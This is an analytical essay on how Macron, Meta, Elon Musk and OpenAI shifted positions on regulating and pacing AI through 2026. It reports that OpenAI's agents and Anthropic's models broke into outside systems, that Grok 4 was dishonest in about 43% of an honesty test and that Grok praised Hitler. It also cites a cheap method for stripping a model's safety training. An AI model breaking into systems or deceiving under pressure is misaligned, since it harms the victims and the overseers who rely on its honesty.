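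That September, Macron returned to the idea of international institutions. While receiving Pope Leo XIV, he called for an international organisation for AI, so that the best models would not end up "in the hands of a few", AFP reported. The left-wing presidential candidate Jean-Luc Mélenchon backed the idea, and his Socialist rival Olivier Faure wanted a French agency to test AI before release, as regulators do with medicines.

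On 9 November Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed it, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. According to Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026), the signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, industry-wide accountability, and better sharing of information and early warnings. They also wanted a "clear, understandable, and predictable regulatory framework", according to the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026).

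*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the companies promised ways to shut down their models, but that the text sets no shared limits on risk. The French safety group CeSIA said the text was too weak. Google, Meta, China and the United States did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussion. Neither did Germany or Italy, France's partners in the 2023 paper.

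Three weeks later, France and six other EU countries launched the European Future AI Initiative, a nonprofit laboratory for open research. Private partners promised €800 million over five years and governments planned to supply 100 million hours of chip time a year, according to the Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026). That equals about 11,400 chips running continuously, which is enough for serious research but small next to the largest American data centres. Around the same time, Macron told Politico that Europe was falling behind and needed a leading model of its own. In the same interview, according to Kommersant, he proposed independent pre-release tests under an international mechanism and common safety standards to discuss with Washington and Beijing.

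### Champions, growth, Washington and missing standards

The founding of Mistral best explains France's reversal in 2023. France accepted duties for general-purpose systems in December 2022, Mistral was founded the following April, and by November the government opposed such duties. Macron was president throughout, so a change of leadership doesn't explain the reversal. ChatGPT probably contributed too, since it led Parliament to demand stricter rules than those France had accepted. But if France had objected only to the stricter rules, it could have defended the 2022 text instead of proposing a code without penalties.

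National industry also shaped the Omnibus. The final deal freed AI in machinery from having to meet both the AI Act and the EU's machinery law, after lobbying by the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz.

The Commission's wider turn came from worries about growth that predated Trump's return. Von der Leyen commissioned Draghi's study 14 months before the American election, and he published it two months before the vote. The Commission wanted to show companies that it was listening, and the liability directive and the high-risk rules were easy targets.

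In April 2025 Washington's mission to the EU objected to the draft code of practice, and in August Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules hurt American companies. This pressure may have affected the timing of the Omnibus, but pleasing Washington was probably not the Commission's main aim. The rules on general-purpose models, which fall most heavily on American developers, survived, and much of the relief went to European manufacturers, banks and employers.

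The delay also had a practical cause. The European standards bodies were late with the technical standards that set out how a company can comply, and several countries had not appointed regulators. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) lists "acknowledged implementation challenges" among the reasons for the amendment. The Commission's original plan fits this explanation well, because it tied the start of the duties to the arrival of the standards. But missing standards do not explain the exemption for machinery or the withdrawal of the liability directive.

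Europe's support for pacing in 2026 followed the break-ins, which von der Leyen cited. It also suited European industry, because a limit on frontier capabilities would slow OpenAI and Anthropic long before it affected Mistral, giving Mistral time to catch up. Macron's proposal for independent tests before release is better evidence that he changed his position on the question he faced in 2023, because Mistral would have to pass the tests too.

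## Meta: open models, from research practice to American advantage

The pre-release tests Macron proposes matter most for models with open weights, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Meta did more than any other large American company to make open weights common. It has consistently asked governments not to restrict them, increasingly on the grounds that they benefit the United States. But in 2026 it stopped publishing its best models.

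### What governments lose when weights are public

A developer that keeps its weights private can refuse requests, block a customer or correct a fault for everyone at once. The US government could halt access to two Anthropic models in June 2026 because Anthropic controlled it. If the weights had been public, the same order could have stopped new downloads from American sites but not the use of existing copies.

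Users can also train a published model further to remove its safeguards. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade and colleagues undid most of the safety training of one of Meta's chat models for less than $200, without damaging its general abilities.

Some controls still work after a model is published, because running millions of copies takes many chips. Belfield points out that an inspector would have few companies to check, but this applies to building models and helps little with those already in circulation.

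### From LLaMA to the essay of July 2024

Meta released its first LLaMA models in February 2023, giving the weights only to researchers who applied and prohibiting commercial use. About a week later, someone posted the weights on the forum 4chan. Meta sent takedown notices, but copies kept circulating. Two US senators asked Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, how the company had assessed the risk of misuse.

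In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 for commercial use as well. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed separate permission, and the terms banned military uses. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, objected that such restrictions meant Llama 2 was not open source, according to Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple’s ‘Constrained’ Platform Is the ‘Major Reason’*.

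Zuckerberg gave his fullest defence of releasing open models in July 2024, in an essay that accompanied Llama 3.1. Part of his argument was commercial. He resented Apple's control over what Meta could build on the iPhone and did not want to depend on a rival's AI in the same way. He expected outside developers who adopted Llama to improve the tools around it. Publishing the weights cost Meta little revenue because, as he put it, "selling access to AI models isn't our business model".

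On safety, he thought open models would have fewer accidental faults because more people could examine them. He expected large institutions to counter deliberate misuse, since they could run the same models on far more computing power than a small group of attackers.

He told those who wanted to keep American models from China that closing the models would not work, because China was good at espionage and a model fits on a thumb drive. He said closed models would leave advanced AI with a few large companies and America's adversaries, while universities and startups went without. His warning about weak security is reasonable, but anyone can download a published model, while a thief has to get into the company and may get caught.

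In April 2024 Zuckerberg, who had never promised to publish everything, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meta would hold back a model if its abilities changed in a way that made release irresponsible. In February 2025 Meta turned this into a written policy, under which it would not release a system it judged "high" risk until it had reduced the danger.

### An American standard

On 1 November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some from institutes of the People's Liberation Army, had adapted an early Llama model for military intelligence work. Meta replied that the researchers had broken its terms and that one outdated model hardly mattered to China. Such a breach shows how little a licence can do to stop a foreign army from using an open model. Meta was probably right that the model hardly mattered, since the researchers had used a small one and little military data.

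Three days later Meta let American defence and security agencies and their contractors use Llama, an exception to its ban on military use. Nick Clegg, then its head of global affairs, argued that the United States and its allies would benefit if American open models became the world's standard. Meta announced this the day before the presidential election, so Trump's victory cannot have caused the change.

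DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, giving Meta a Chinese rival to cite in its argument for open models. DeepSeek also published smaller versions built on Meta's Llama. Nine days after the release, Zuckerberg told investors that one open standard would prevail worldwide and that it should be American. In its advice on the AI Action Plan that March, Meta presented open models as essential to winning the race with China and asked officials to treat training on publicly available data as lawful. The final plan endorsed open models.

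DeepSeek's R1 strengthened the case for open models that Meta had already made in 2024. Its effect elsewhere depended on what people already wanted. OpenAI published two open-weight language models in August 2025, its first since 2019, while Dario Amodei used R1 to argue for tighter controls on chips.

Zuckerberg described the same models differently to Europeans. In August 2024 he and Daniel Ek, the head of Spotify, wrote in The Economist that open models gave Europe a chance to compete, which it was wasting through fragmented regulation. Open models could help both Europe and the United States, since anyone can use them cheaply, but Zuckerberg clearly meant the argument about American advantage for Americans.

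Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, who had succeeded Clegg, said the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act. The refusal fits better with Meta's opposition to special duties on developers, which it had already shown over SB 1047, than with a concern about open models. Openness may have been part of the problem, since a developer can hardly monitor incidents involving copies that other people run, but Mistral also publishes open weights and signed the code.

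### The closed model

On 30 July 2025 Zuckerberg published a letter on "personal superintelligence", meaning very capable AI that helps individuals pursue their own goals. Citing safety, he wrote that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*). Two weeks earlier, however, the New York Times had reported that leaders of Meta's new AI laboratory were discussing a move to closed models after Llama 4's disappointing reception that spring.

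The laboratory released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 without open weights. Outsiders could use it in Meta's apps, and a few partners got a private connection to it. These limits made it "even more proprietary" than the paid models of Meta's rivals, according to Fortune (2026). Alexandr Wang, who had joined from Scale AI to run Meta's AI work, said at the time that the company planned to open future versions (The Decoder).

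### Kimi K3 and the letter of July 2026

The Chinese company Moonshot AI then released Kimi K3, which Axios' *AI's manifesto war* described as reaching frontier-level performance with open weights. Some in Washington considered banning Chinese models, which American companies were already using because they were cheap. On 24 July, a group led by Nvidia and Microsoft published an open letter against "premature restrictions".

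By 2 August, 235 companies had signed the letter, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). They included Meta, Google, a16z and, a little later, OpenAI. Anthropic declined. The signatories asked for more computing power for startups and researchers, shared training data and evaluation tools, and legal protection for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Signing did not require a company to publish anything, so OpenAI could sign while selling closed models, and Meta could sign although it had no open Muse model when the letter came out.

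Kimi K3 divided people much as R1 had. Jensen Huang of Nvidia concluded that America needed open models of its own, while Amodei of Anthropic wanted compulsory safety tests and tighter controls on chips and distillation. Each man's position suited his company, though that does not make it wrong. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and Anthropic sells access to closed models.

In a Wall Street Journal article on 28 July, Zuckerberg asked whether superintelligence would be "centralized and restricted to a few institutions" or would empower everyone (Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026)). He told the Financial Times the same day that the United States should not ban Chinese models, according to The American Conservative. His opposition to a ban suggests that Meta was not interested only in shutting out foreign competition.

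### A partial return to open weights

On 10 August Meta released Muse Glimmer, a family of small models that run on a laptop, along with a 6,500-word essay by Zuckerberg (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’*). He complained that American laboratories faced restrictions on training data that foreign ones did not. He also defended distillation, saying people should be free to "learn from anything you can observe" (eWeek, *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI*). OpenAI and Anthropic had lobbied for help against large-scale distillation, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). Meta is trying to catch up with both companies, so it would benefit from the freedom Zuckerberg wants.

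He also promised that Meta's board would have authority over the safety criteria for future releases. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute objected that Meta's path led to "human replacement and disempowerment" and called for governments to arrange a pause (Fortune (2026)).

In October Meta released a closed model and an open one within three days. *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduces the Wonder series as Meta's most capable models, available only through its own services. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announces the large open model Meta had promised, apparently a version of Muse Spark 1.2. Meta already had Muse Spark 1.3 by then, so the open model was behind its closed ones.

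| Model | Date | Access |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | February 2023 | Weights for approved researchers |
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | Open weights; special permission for companies with over 700 million users |
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | Closed |
| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | Open weights, with few conditions on use |
| Muse Wonder | 12 October 2026 | Closed |
| Muse Spark Open | 15 October 2026 | Open weights; commercial limits on selling access |

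Under the licence for Muse Spark Open, a business with more than $20 million in yearly revenue needs an agreement with Meta before it sells access to the model, according to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*. Llama's limit of 700 million users had excluded only a few very large companies. The new limit covers most established cloud companies, while DeepSeek lets them host its models without one.

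Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters but uses only 42 billion of them for each token. Stored at one byte per parameter, it takes 816 gigabytes, which fits in the combined memory of two high-end Apple desktops. MIRI's draft treaty would require monitoring of hardware more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s. The two desktops are far below that threshold, so inspectors looking for data centres would not find them.

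Meta gave the model extra safety training and says the model met the company's own conditions for release. It published some results with the weights and promised to publish the full evaluation report later. Releasing a model before its full report would matter less if the model were closed, because the developer could still withdraw it if outside readers found a problem.

### The case for open weights, and the reply

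The best argument for open weights is that without them, a few companies could control the strongest AI. Everyone else would then depend on those companies' prices, judgement and security, and a government could pressure all of those companies at once. With open weights, a hospital can keep its patients' data on its own computers, and customers don't have to worry that a supplier will withdraw the model. Researchers can study the model's inner workings without asking permission.

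Open weights can also help with defence. Attackers will use advanced AI whether or not the law allows it, so defenders need comparable AI to find weaknesses first. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the text of the July letter, adds that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. The break-ins by closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic, disclosed that month, were good evidence for this.

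The letter's signatories admit that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace. This is a reason to wait when the danger is uncertain, since a company can publish a model later but cannot withdraw it once it is published. Waiting also hinders safety researchers less than they imply, because researchers can learn much from last year's models.

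How much defenders benefit depends on the kind of attack. A software company can fix a flaw within days and send the correction to every customer. A new disease would require a vaccine, which takes months to develop and longer to distribute. According to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*, Amodei's main objection is that capable open models could help people turn publicly available information into biological weapons. The large institutions with more computing power that Zuckerberg describes would help little against such weapons.

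Supporters can answer that Kimi K3 is already public, so an American model of similar ability adds little danger. That is a fair defence of Muse Spark Open, which Meta compares with the leading Chinese models, but it does not justify publishing a much stronger model. If each developer releases a model slightly stronger than the best one already public, public models will keep getting stronger without anyone having decided that the stronger ones are safe.

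Any agreement to slow or restrict frontier AI would need rules on publishing models that bind both the United States and China. If only the United States stopped open releases, attackers could still use Chinese models. Banning Chinese models in the United States wouldn't stop attackers from using them either, and it would deprive law-abiding American companies of them.

The accord that Meta and five other companies signed with Trump in September does not solve this. At a meeting on 3 December, the signatories agreed to announce by the end of the year controls to check that models do not get into computer systems in unexpected ways, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Meta cannot monitor a copy of Muse Spark Open on someone else's desktop the way it can monitor Muse Wonder, which it offers through its own services.

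### Belief, business or Washington

Zuckerberg's belief in openness was conditional. He had said in advance that he might hold back a dangerous model, and Meta kept Muse Spark closed. Six months later, Meta openly released a later version, which it had found safe enough after extra training, but it kept the stronger Muse Wonder closed and sells access to it. Danger may have delayed the open release, but it does not explain well why Meta's best model is always closed.

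Meta's commercial interests would predict the closed model, given how its business changed. In 2024 Meta did not sell access to its models, and Zuckerberg gave this as his reason for openness. Over the following year, according to Jewish World Review, it began to favour proprietary models that it could charge for. By 2026 Zuckerberg's reason no longer held, and Meta had enormous spending on chips and staff to recover.

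But Meta does not depend on this new income. *Meta Sparks A Price War* notes that Meta undercut most rivals when it began selling Muse Spark 1.1, and that advertising revenue can cover the cost. Giving away an older model also puts pressure on rivals' prices. This explanation can look too convenient because it covers both opening and closing models, but it also predicts which models Meta would keep and whom it would charge for the rest.

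Adapting to Washington does not explain why Meta closed its flagship model, because it did so nine months after the White House backed open weights in July 2025. In June 2026 officials were still pressing Meta to submit its models to a voluntary review that OpenAI and Google had already joined (Hale (2026), in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*). The administration's plan to exempt cheaper open models from that review became public on 5 August, five days before Muse Glimmer came out (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). Meta must have prepared the release well before the plan was public.

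Kimi K3 cannot have prompted Meta's return to open weights either, because Wang had announced the plan in April. It may have led Meta to move faster, and it certainly gave Meta the language to argue for the return. Politics explains how Meta argued for open models much better than it explains which models Meta released.

Staff changes played some part. Wang took over the AI work in 2025, and Yann LeCun, the company's best-known advocate of open research, left at the end of that year. But Zuckerberg was responsible for the change. He controls a majority of the shareholder votes, hired Wang, and wrote both the 2024 essay and the 2025 letter. If Meta publishes the weights of its best model while still selling access to it, that will be better evidence that he believes in open models than any of his essays.

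## Elon Musk: warning, regulating and racing

Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, has said since 2014 that AI could destroy humanity. He also co-founded OpenAI and later started a competitor, xAI. For a decade he asked governments to regulate AI, and then he joined an administration that was removing AI rules. The table compares his statements with what he and his companies did at about the same time.

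| Date | Words | Deeds |
|---|---|---|
| October 2014 to December 2015 | AI is probably the biggest threat to human existence and may need national and international oversight | Gives $10 million to the Future of Life Institute; co-founds OpenAI |
| July to September 2017 | Governments should regulate before harm occurs; competition between states over AI is the likeliest cause of a third world war | Seeks control of a for-profit OpenAI, then leaves in February 2018 |
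| March 2023 | Signs the letter asking for a six-month pause (published 22 March) | Incorporates xAI in Nevada (9 March) |
| November 2023 | Asks for an independent referee at the Bletchley summit | xAI unveils its chatbot, Grok, the same week |
| August 2024 | Supports California's SB 1047 | xAI is bringing about 100,000 chips into use in Memphis |
| January to May 2025 | Puts the chance of annihilation at about 20% | Works for the administration that revokes Biden's AI order |
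| July 2025 | xAI says it supports AI safety | xAI releases Grok 4 without a safety report and signs one of the three chapters of the EU code |
| July 2026 | Nobody can stop AI | SpaceX, which now owns xAI, rents chips to Anthropic |
| September 2026 | "Dario is right" about slowing down | xAI joins the White House accord |
| October 2026 | Laws come too slowly, so rival laboratories should test each other's models | Announces a new name for xAI that uses Trump's preferred term |

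### From the first warnings to OpenAI

Musk told an audience at MIT in October 2014 that he was increasingly inclined to favour regulatory oversight of AI, "maybe at the national and international level". His gift to the Future of Life Institute three months later paid for research on keeping AI beneficial. He then gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years, according to *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026).

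Emails that later became court exhibits show the reasoning behind OpenAI. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, so it would be better for someone other than Google to do it first. Musk particularly distrusted Google because he thought its co-founder Larry Page cared too little about whether humans survived. Musk has defended his own AI companies with much the same argument as Altman's ever since.

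In July 2017 Musk told a meeting of US governors that regulators usually act years after accidents happen, which would be too late with AI. Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, questioned regulating something before anyone understood it. Musk replied that a new agency should begin by learning what companies were doing. This was a modest first step, similar to the reporting duty Biden introduced in 2023.

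Musk made his remark about a third world war that September, days after Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world. Musk had just signed an open letter asking the United Nations to protect people from autonomous weapons. He clearly thought a race between states was dangerous, but he did not propose a treaty on AI in general.

### A pause letter and a new laboratory

xAI already existed on paper when Musk signed the pause letter. He therefore did not try to stop the race, fail, and only then decide to join it. He may have sincerely wanted a pause and prepared for the likelier case that nobody would agree to one. But the pause would also have cost him nothing, since xAI had no model yet, and it would have given him six months to catch up.

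When he presented the company that July, he said he would pause the development of superintelligence if he could, but that a pause did not seem realistic. He also told two members of Congress that China was interested in an international framework for regulating AI. At Bletchley he approved of Rishi Sunak's decision to invite China, and asked for a referee who could watch the leading companies and raise the alarm. Good relations with Beijing suited him because Tesla has a large factory in Shanghai, but his view also follows from what he said about war in 2017.

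Musk's support for SB 1047 in August 2024 is stronger evidence that he was sincere, because the bill would have applied to xAI. The company's new data centre, Colossus, had about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, making it about as powerful as the smallest clusters that Biden's order required companies to report. A training run there could have reached the bill's threshold in about a month.

xAI would then have had to comply with the bill, like the larger competitors that opposed it. Musk may have reckoned that it would burden them too, but he could have let them kill it without saying anything.

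### In the Trump administration

Musk endorsed Trump in July 2024, days after the Republicans drafted a platform that promised to repeal Biden's AI order. From January to May 2025 he led the Department of Government Efficiency, which cut federal spending and staff. There is no public sign that the repeal was his idea, or that he tried to save the order, even though it gave the government the kind of information he had asked for in 2017.

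Musk looked back on his time in government in October 2026, in a podcast interview with his biographer Walter Isaacson. According to an edited Chinese translation on the website Huxiu, he said he had wanted freer markets, less red tape and a healthier budget. He thought he had stayed in government too long and that this had slowed xAI down. He did not list AI policy among his aims, although few people outside the government had warned about AI for longer or had better access to the president.

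### xAI's safety record

xAI had signed the Seoul commitments of 2024, which gave companies until the Paris summit to publish their risk limits. It published a draft in February 2025 that covered only future models, missed its own deadline for a final version that May, and finished the document in August.

The final framework sets numerical limits, which are easier to check than vaguer promises, but some are very loose. To measure the risk of losing control of a model, xAI used a test called MASK, which checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise treats as true. xAI would release a model as long as it was dishonest in less than half of the cases, and Grok 4 passed with a dishonesty rate of about 43%. An honesty test also provides little evidence about whether a model could copy itself or sabotage its developers' work, which are the abilities the British institute tests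 for.

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, about six weeks before it published any safety results for the model. Safety researchers at its competitors OpenAI and Anthropic, which normally published such results on release, called this irresponsible. In the week of the release, an earlier version of Grok praised Hitler on Musk's social network, X, and xAI apologised. The Future of Life Institute, which Musk had helped to fund, gave the company a D for safety that summer. Around the end of 2025, users got Grok to undress women and children in photographs, and regulators in several countries opened investigations.

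xAI signed only the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice. It called the copyright provisions overreach and said that other parts were harmful to innovation. In December 2025 it sued California over a law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. In both cases xAI fought disclosure about data and left safety rules alone, so its position on regulation was at least consistent. The practical record is much weaker than the position, and it is hard to blame that on other people, because Musk controls the company.

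### "Join the club"

xAI became part of SpaceX in February 2026, according to Roy, in *It's a Brave New World*. Three months later SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic about 325,000 graphics processors at its data centres in Memphis, more than three times as many chips as Colossus had in 2024. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning* puts the price at $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year. It also reports that Grok 5 was in training at the second Memphis site.

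When The Economist asked Musk in July 2026 about the race with OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered, "You can just sort of be sad about it or join the club", according to The News International's *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (2026). MyJoyOnline's *'Let's enjoy the ride' says Elon Musk, as AI fears mount* reports that he was still worried about the risks but said that "even if I wanted to stop it, I couldn't". According to Advanced Television's *Musk* (2026), he also saw no point in trying to slow AI down.

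Musk gave the interview the day before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. On 12 September he endorsed Dario Amodei's essay asking the industry to slow down. Musk's post was only three words long, while Altman agreed with the essay and also promised to give independent evaluators the same access as an employee, according to The American Conservative's *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown*.

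Grech (2026), in *Dario Is Right*, argues that Musk gave up nothing by saying those words and complains that he said nothing more to defend the position after Trump rejected it. That is slightly unfair. According to Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, Musk said on a podcast on 14 September that the danger was "very significant at this point", and that people should believe employees of Anthropic and OpenAI who called their own models very dangerous. However, these remarks did not address the slowdown.

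The break-ins and the warnings from employees could plausibly explain the change between July and September, and Musk himself gave the warnings as his reason. His companies' conduct so far does little to support that explanation. xAI joined the White House accord, but so did its main competitors. Musk has not matched Altman's promise to the evaluators, and SpaceX still rents chips to a company whose models he says people should fear.

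After the midterm elections, the Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. She supports the Sanders and Casar bill, under which people who break the ban could face up to 20 years in prison. Rediff's *Brave new world* reports that Musk replied to her call with "It's a Brave New World". He did not say whether he supported a pause, and he did not explain the phrase, which is the title of a dystopian novel and could refer to AI or to Ansari's plan.

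### Testing "it is coming anyway"

Isaacson asked Musk how he could call for a pause and then build large models. Musk answered that no individual could stop the race, so he could either watch or take part, and taking part might let him steer the technology. This is a serious argument because, if AI will arrive at the same time whatever Musk does, a careful developer at the front could make it safer, while staying out would achieve nothing.

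Musk's argument for joining the AI race assumes that joining does not speed it up, which his own account makes doubtful. In the same interview, he said that OpenAI, which he had helped to found as a safeguard against Google, set off the fiercest competition when it turned commercial. He said that Anthropic's founders then left OpenAI to build a safer company and intensified the competition further. By his account, the strategy had already failed twice, and he did not explain why xAI would be different.

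The other assumption is that the new developer is more careful than existing ones. Musk wants models that seek the truth and are curious about the universe, because he thinks a curious AI would find humans worth preserving. Even if he is right about curiosity, a framework that allows dishonesty in almost half of the test cases is a weak first step towards truthful models.

Musk's quarrel with OpenAI explains some things that his own account leaves out. In 2024 he sued the company, Altman and Greg Brockman, accusing them of turning a charity into a business. On 18 May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims (CBS News, *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*). Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had broken its promises, and Musk said he would appeal. A court also dismissed xAI's claim that OpenAI had induced an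 engineer to steal trade secrets (South China Morning Post, *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026).

The trial produced evidence about Musk's motives. Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that, according to OpenAI's lawyers, Musk had known of the plan for a for-profit company since at least 2017 and had registered one himself through his family office. In emails that OpenAI has published, he insisted on initial control of the new company and later proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla. He testified that he had believed Altman's reassurances until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023. He may well have felt deceived, but profit cannot have been his main objection, because he had wanted to run a for-profit OpenAI himself.

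Gold and Delouya add that the court saw messages in which Musk and Mark Zuckerberg discussed buying OpenAI together. Musk asked for the damages to go to OpenAI's nonprofit arm rather than to him, but he also wanted the court to remove Altman and undo the company's structure, which would have severely weakened xAI's main competitor. Rivalry therefore explains much of the lawsuit and probably some of the urgency behind xAI, but it cannot explain Musk's warnings, which began more than a year before OpenAI existed.

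Commercial interest fits the actions of Musk's companies better than it fits his statements. SpaceX's AI business lost $2.5 billion on revenue of $818 million in the first quarter of 2026, which gave it good reason to rent out chips. By the third quarter, Anthropic accounted for about 34.5% of SpaceX's total revenue, according to Bloomberg figures cited by IBTimes UK. When Musk endorsed Amodei's essay, he was agreeing with the head of his largest customer. But a slowdown might reduce Anthropic's need for chips while helping Grok catch up, so it is hard to say which position would have earned him more.

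A Los Angeles Times column, *Elon abandons Trump, but AI marches on* (2026), argues that Musk will say "whatever curries favor with power". Some of his behaviour fits that description. In October, after Trump's order on the term "super intelligence", Musk said he would change the name of his AI unit, then SpaceXAI, to SpaceXSI, but he gave no date (Constantin, *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump's AI order*, 2026). The Associated Press article *Elon Musk backs away from Trump's MAGA brand* (2026) reports that he spent more than $400 million on Republicans in the midterms and said after their defeat that he was "not MAGA".

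Musk's warnings about AI have not shifted with his politics. He supported SB 1047 six weeks after endorsing Trump, and in September 2026 he repeated that the danger was significant while the president was dismissing it. His politics better explain why he did so little about the danger when he had an office in Washington.

### Whom Musk trusts

Musk's description of the danger has changed very little in twelve years, though he now also predicts enormous wealth, but he has repeatedly changed his opinion of the people building AI. In 2015 he backed Altman's laboratory, OpenAI, against Google, and in 2023 he backed his own, xAI, against OpenAI. Before renting chips to Anthropic, he met its staff to see whether anyone set off his "evil detector" and found them "very nice and conscientious", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Brands Sam Altman 'So Deceptive'*. By November he was joking on X about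 Anthropic building the superintelligence it fears.

His view of who should regulate has moved further. In 2017 he argued that government had to start early because it is slow. In the Isaacson interview he argued that legislators cannot keep up at all, because a law takes years and models improve within weeks. He now wants the leading laboratories to hold weekly calls and give their competitors access to each new model a week before release. If a competitor managed to design a nuclear bomb with it, the developer would fix the problem before releasing the model.

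Competitors have the skill and the motive to find faults, and the plan needs no new law. But nobody could force a developer to act on what competitors found, and a week is a short time to test a model for biological or cyber weapons capabilities. The plan also covers only models about to be released, and the model that helped break into Hugging Face was still internal to OpenAI.

Musk has been more consistent on relations between states. He said in July 2026 that reviews before release would work only if the leading American and Chinese laboratories both took part, according to Soha's *Elon Musk công khai ý tưởng về tương lai công nghệ AI*. This fits his earlier support for inviting China to Bletchley, and it sets him apart from the politicians he funded, who favour a national lead. In the same interview, he said he would put aside his feud with Altman to make such a system work. Three months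 later, when Isaacson asked whether Altman could be part of it, Musk called him "so deceptive, it's crazy".

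## OpenAI: international oversight, national competition, and oversight again

Sam Altman asked governments to regulate advanced AI in early 2015, several months before he co-founded OpenAI. Since then he has asked for an international inspectorate, for a coalition of democracies to beat authoritarian states, and most recently for limits on how intelligent AI may become. He has been OpenAI's chief executive since 2019, apart from five days in November 2023 when its board dismissed him, so a change of leader explains very little of this shift in position.

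### The blog posts of 2015 and the Charter

Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in *Machine intelligence, part 1*. Musk had asked for oversight a few months earlier, and Dataconomy's *Y Combinator's Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015) presented Altman as following a trend.

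In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, Altman asked the United States and all other governments to regulate the development of such systems. A new American agency would look for groups training them, and companies would regularly show the agency what their systems could do without revealing their methods. Past a certain point, developers might have to work on computers with no outside connection, let third parties review parts of their code, and have a person approve each round of self-improvement. He doubted that these precautions would prevent more than accidents.

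Some people already worried that regulation would let another country build superhuman AI first. Altman replied that a little regulation was unlikely to overcome American companies' "huge head start and density of talent", but ten years later he gave the Senate almost the opposite advice.

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. This was a way to end a race without any government, but OpenAI would itself judge whether a rival was safe enough and close enough, and it has never announced that one was.

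In April 2026 the company published new principles that left out the promise. The index.vn article *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* called this a 180-degree shift, and heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* reported more emphasis on spreading the economic benefits of AI. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website that June, so the company had not formally withdrawn the promise.

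### Licences and an inspectorate in 2023

On 16 May 2023 Altman called for an agency, in testimony to a Senate subcommittee, that would license AI projects above a certain level of capability and take licences away from developers that broke safety standards. He also wanted independent audits and tests for dangerous abilities, such as a model's ability to copy itself.

Six days later, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published a proposal for an IAEA-style authority. To coordinate the leading developers, they suggested either a government project that existing laboratories would join or a yearly limit on growth in capability. They did not specify the limit or a unit for measuring it.

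OpenAI suggested that companies could start by voluntarily adopting some of the rules the inspectorate might one day impose, and that individual countries could then enforce them. It wanted the inspectorate to deal only with threats to human survival and leave other questions, such as what an AI may say, to each country.

The inspectorate would exempt models below a threshold of capability or computing power. The blog Jabberwocking objected that superintelligence was the better part of 20 years away, and that Altman was therefore asking for rules that would affect nobody for a long time. The three men thought the danger was closer, because AI might surpass experts in most fields within ten years. But the critic was right that none of the post's proposals would have applied to the products OpenAI was then selling.

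Altman and his co-authors explained why they did not propose a halt. Building superintelligence was getting cheaper every year and more groups were trying, so stopping it would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and even that might fail. They hoped that tracking computing power and energy use would make an inspectorate workable. The same records could be used to enforce a permanent halt, but enforcement would have to reach smaller and smaller groups as training got cheaper, whereas an inspectorate watching the largest projects could miss a small one without failing.

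OpenAI was meanwhile resisting strict rules in Europe. TIME reported in June 2023, citing documents it had obtained, that the company had urged EU officials in 2022 not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as inherently high-risk. Two days after publishing the post on superintelligence, Altman said OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, then withdrew the threat within days. This does not strictly contradict what he asked of Washington, since GPT-3 was far below his threshold, but OpenAI was lobbying against strict rules for its existing models while supporting them for models it might build later.

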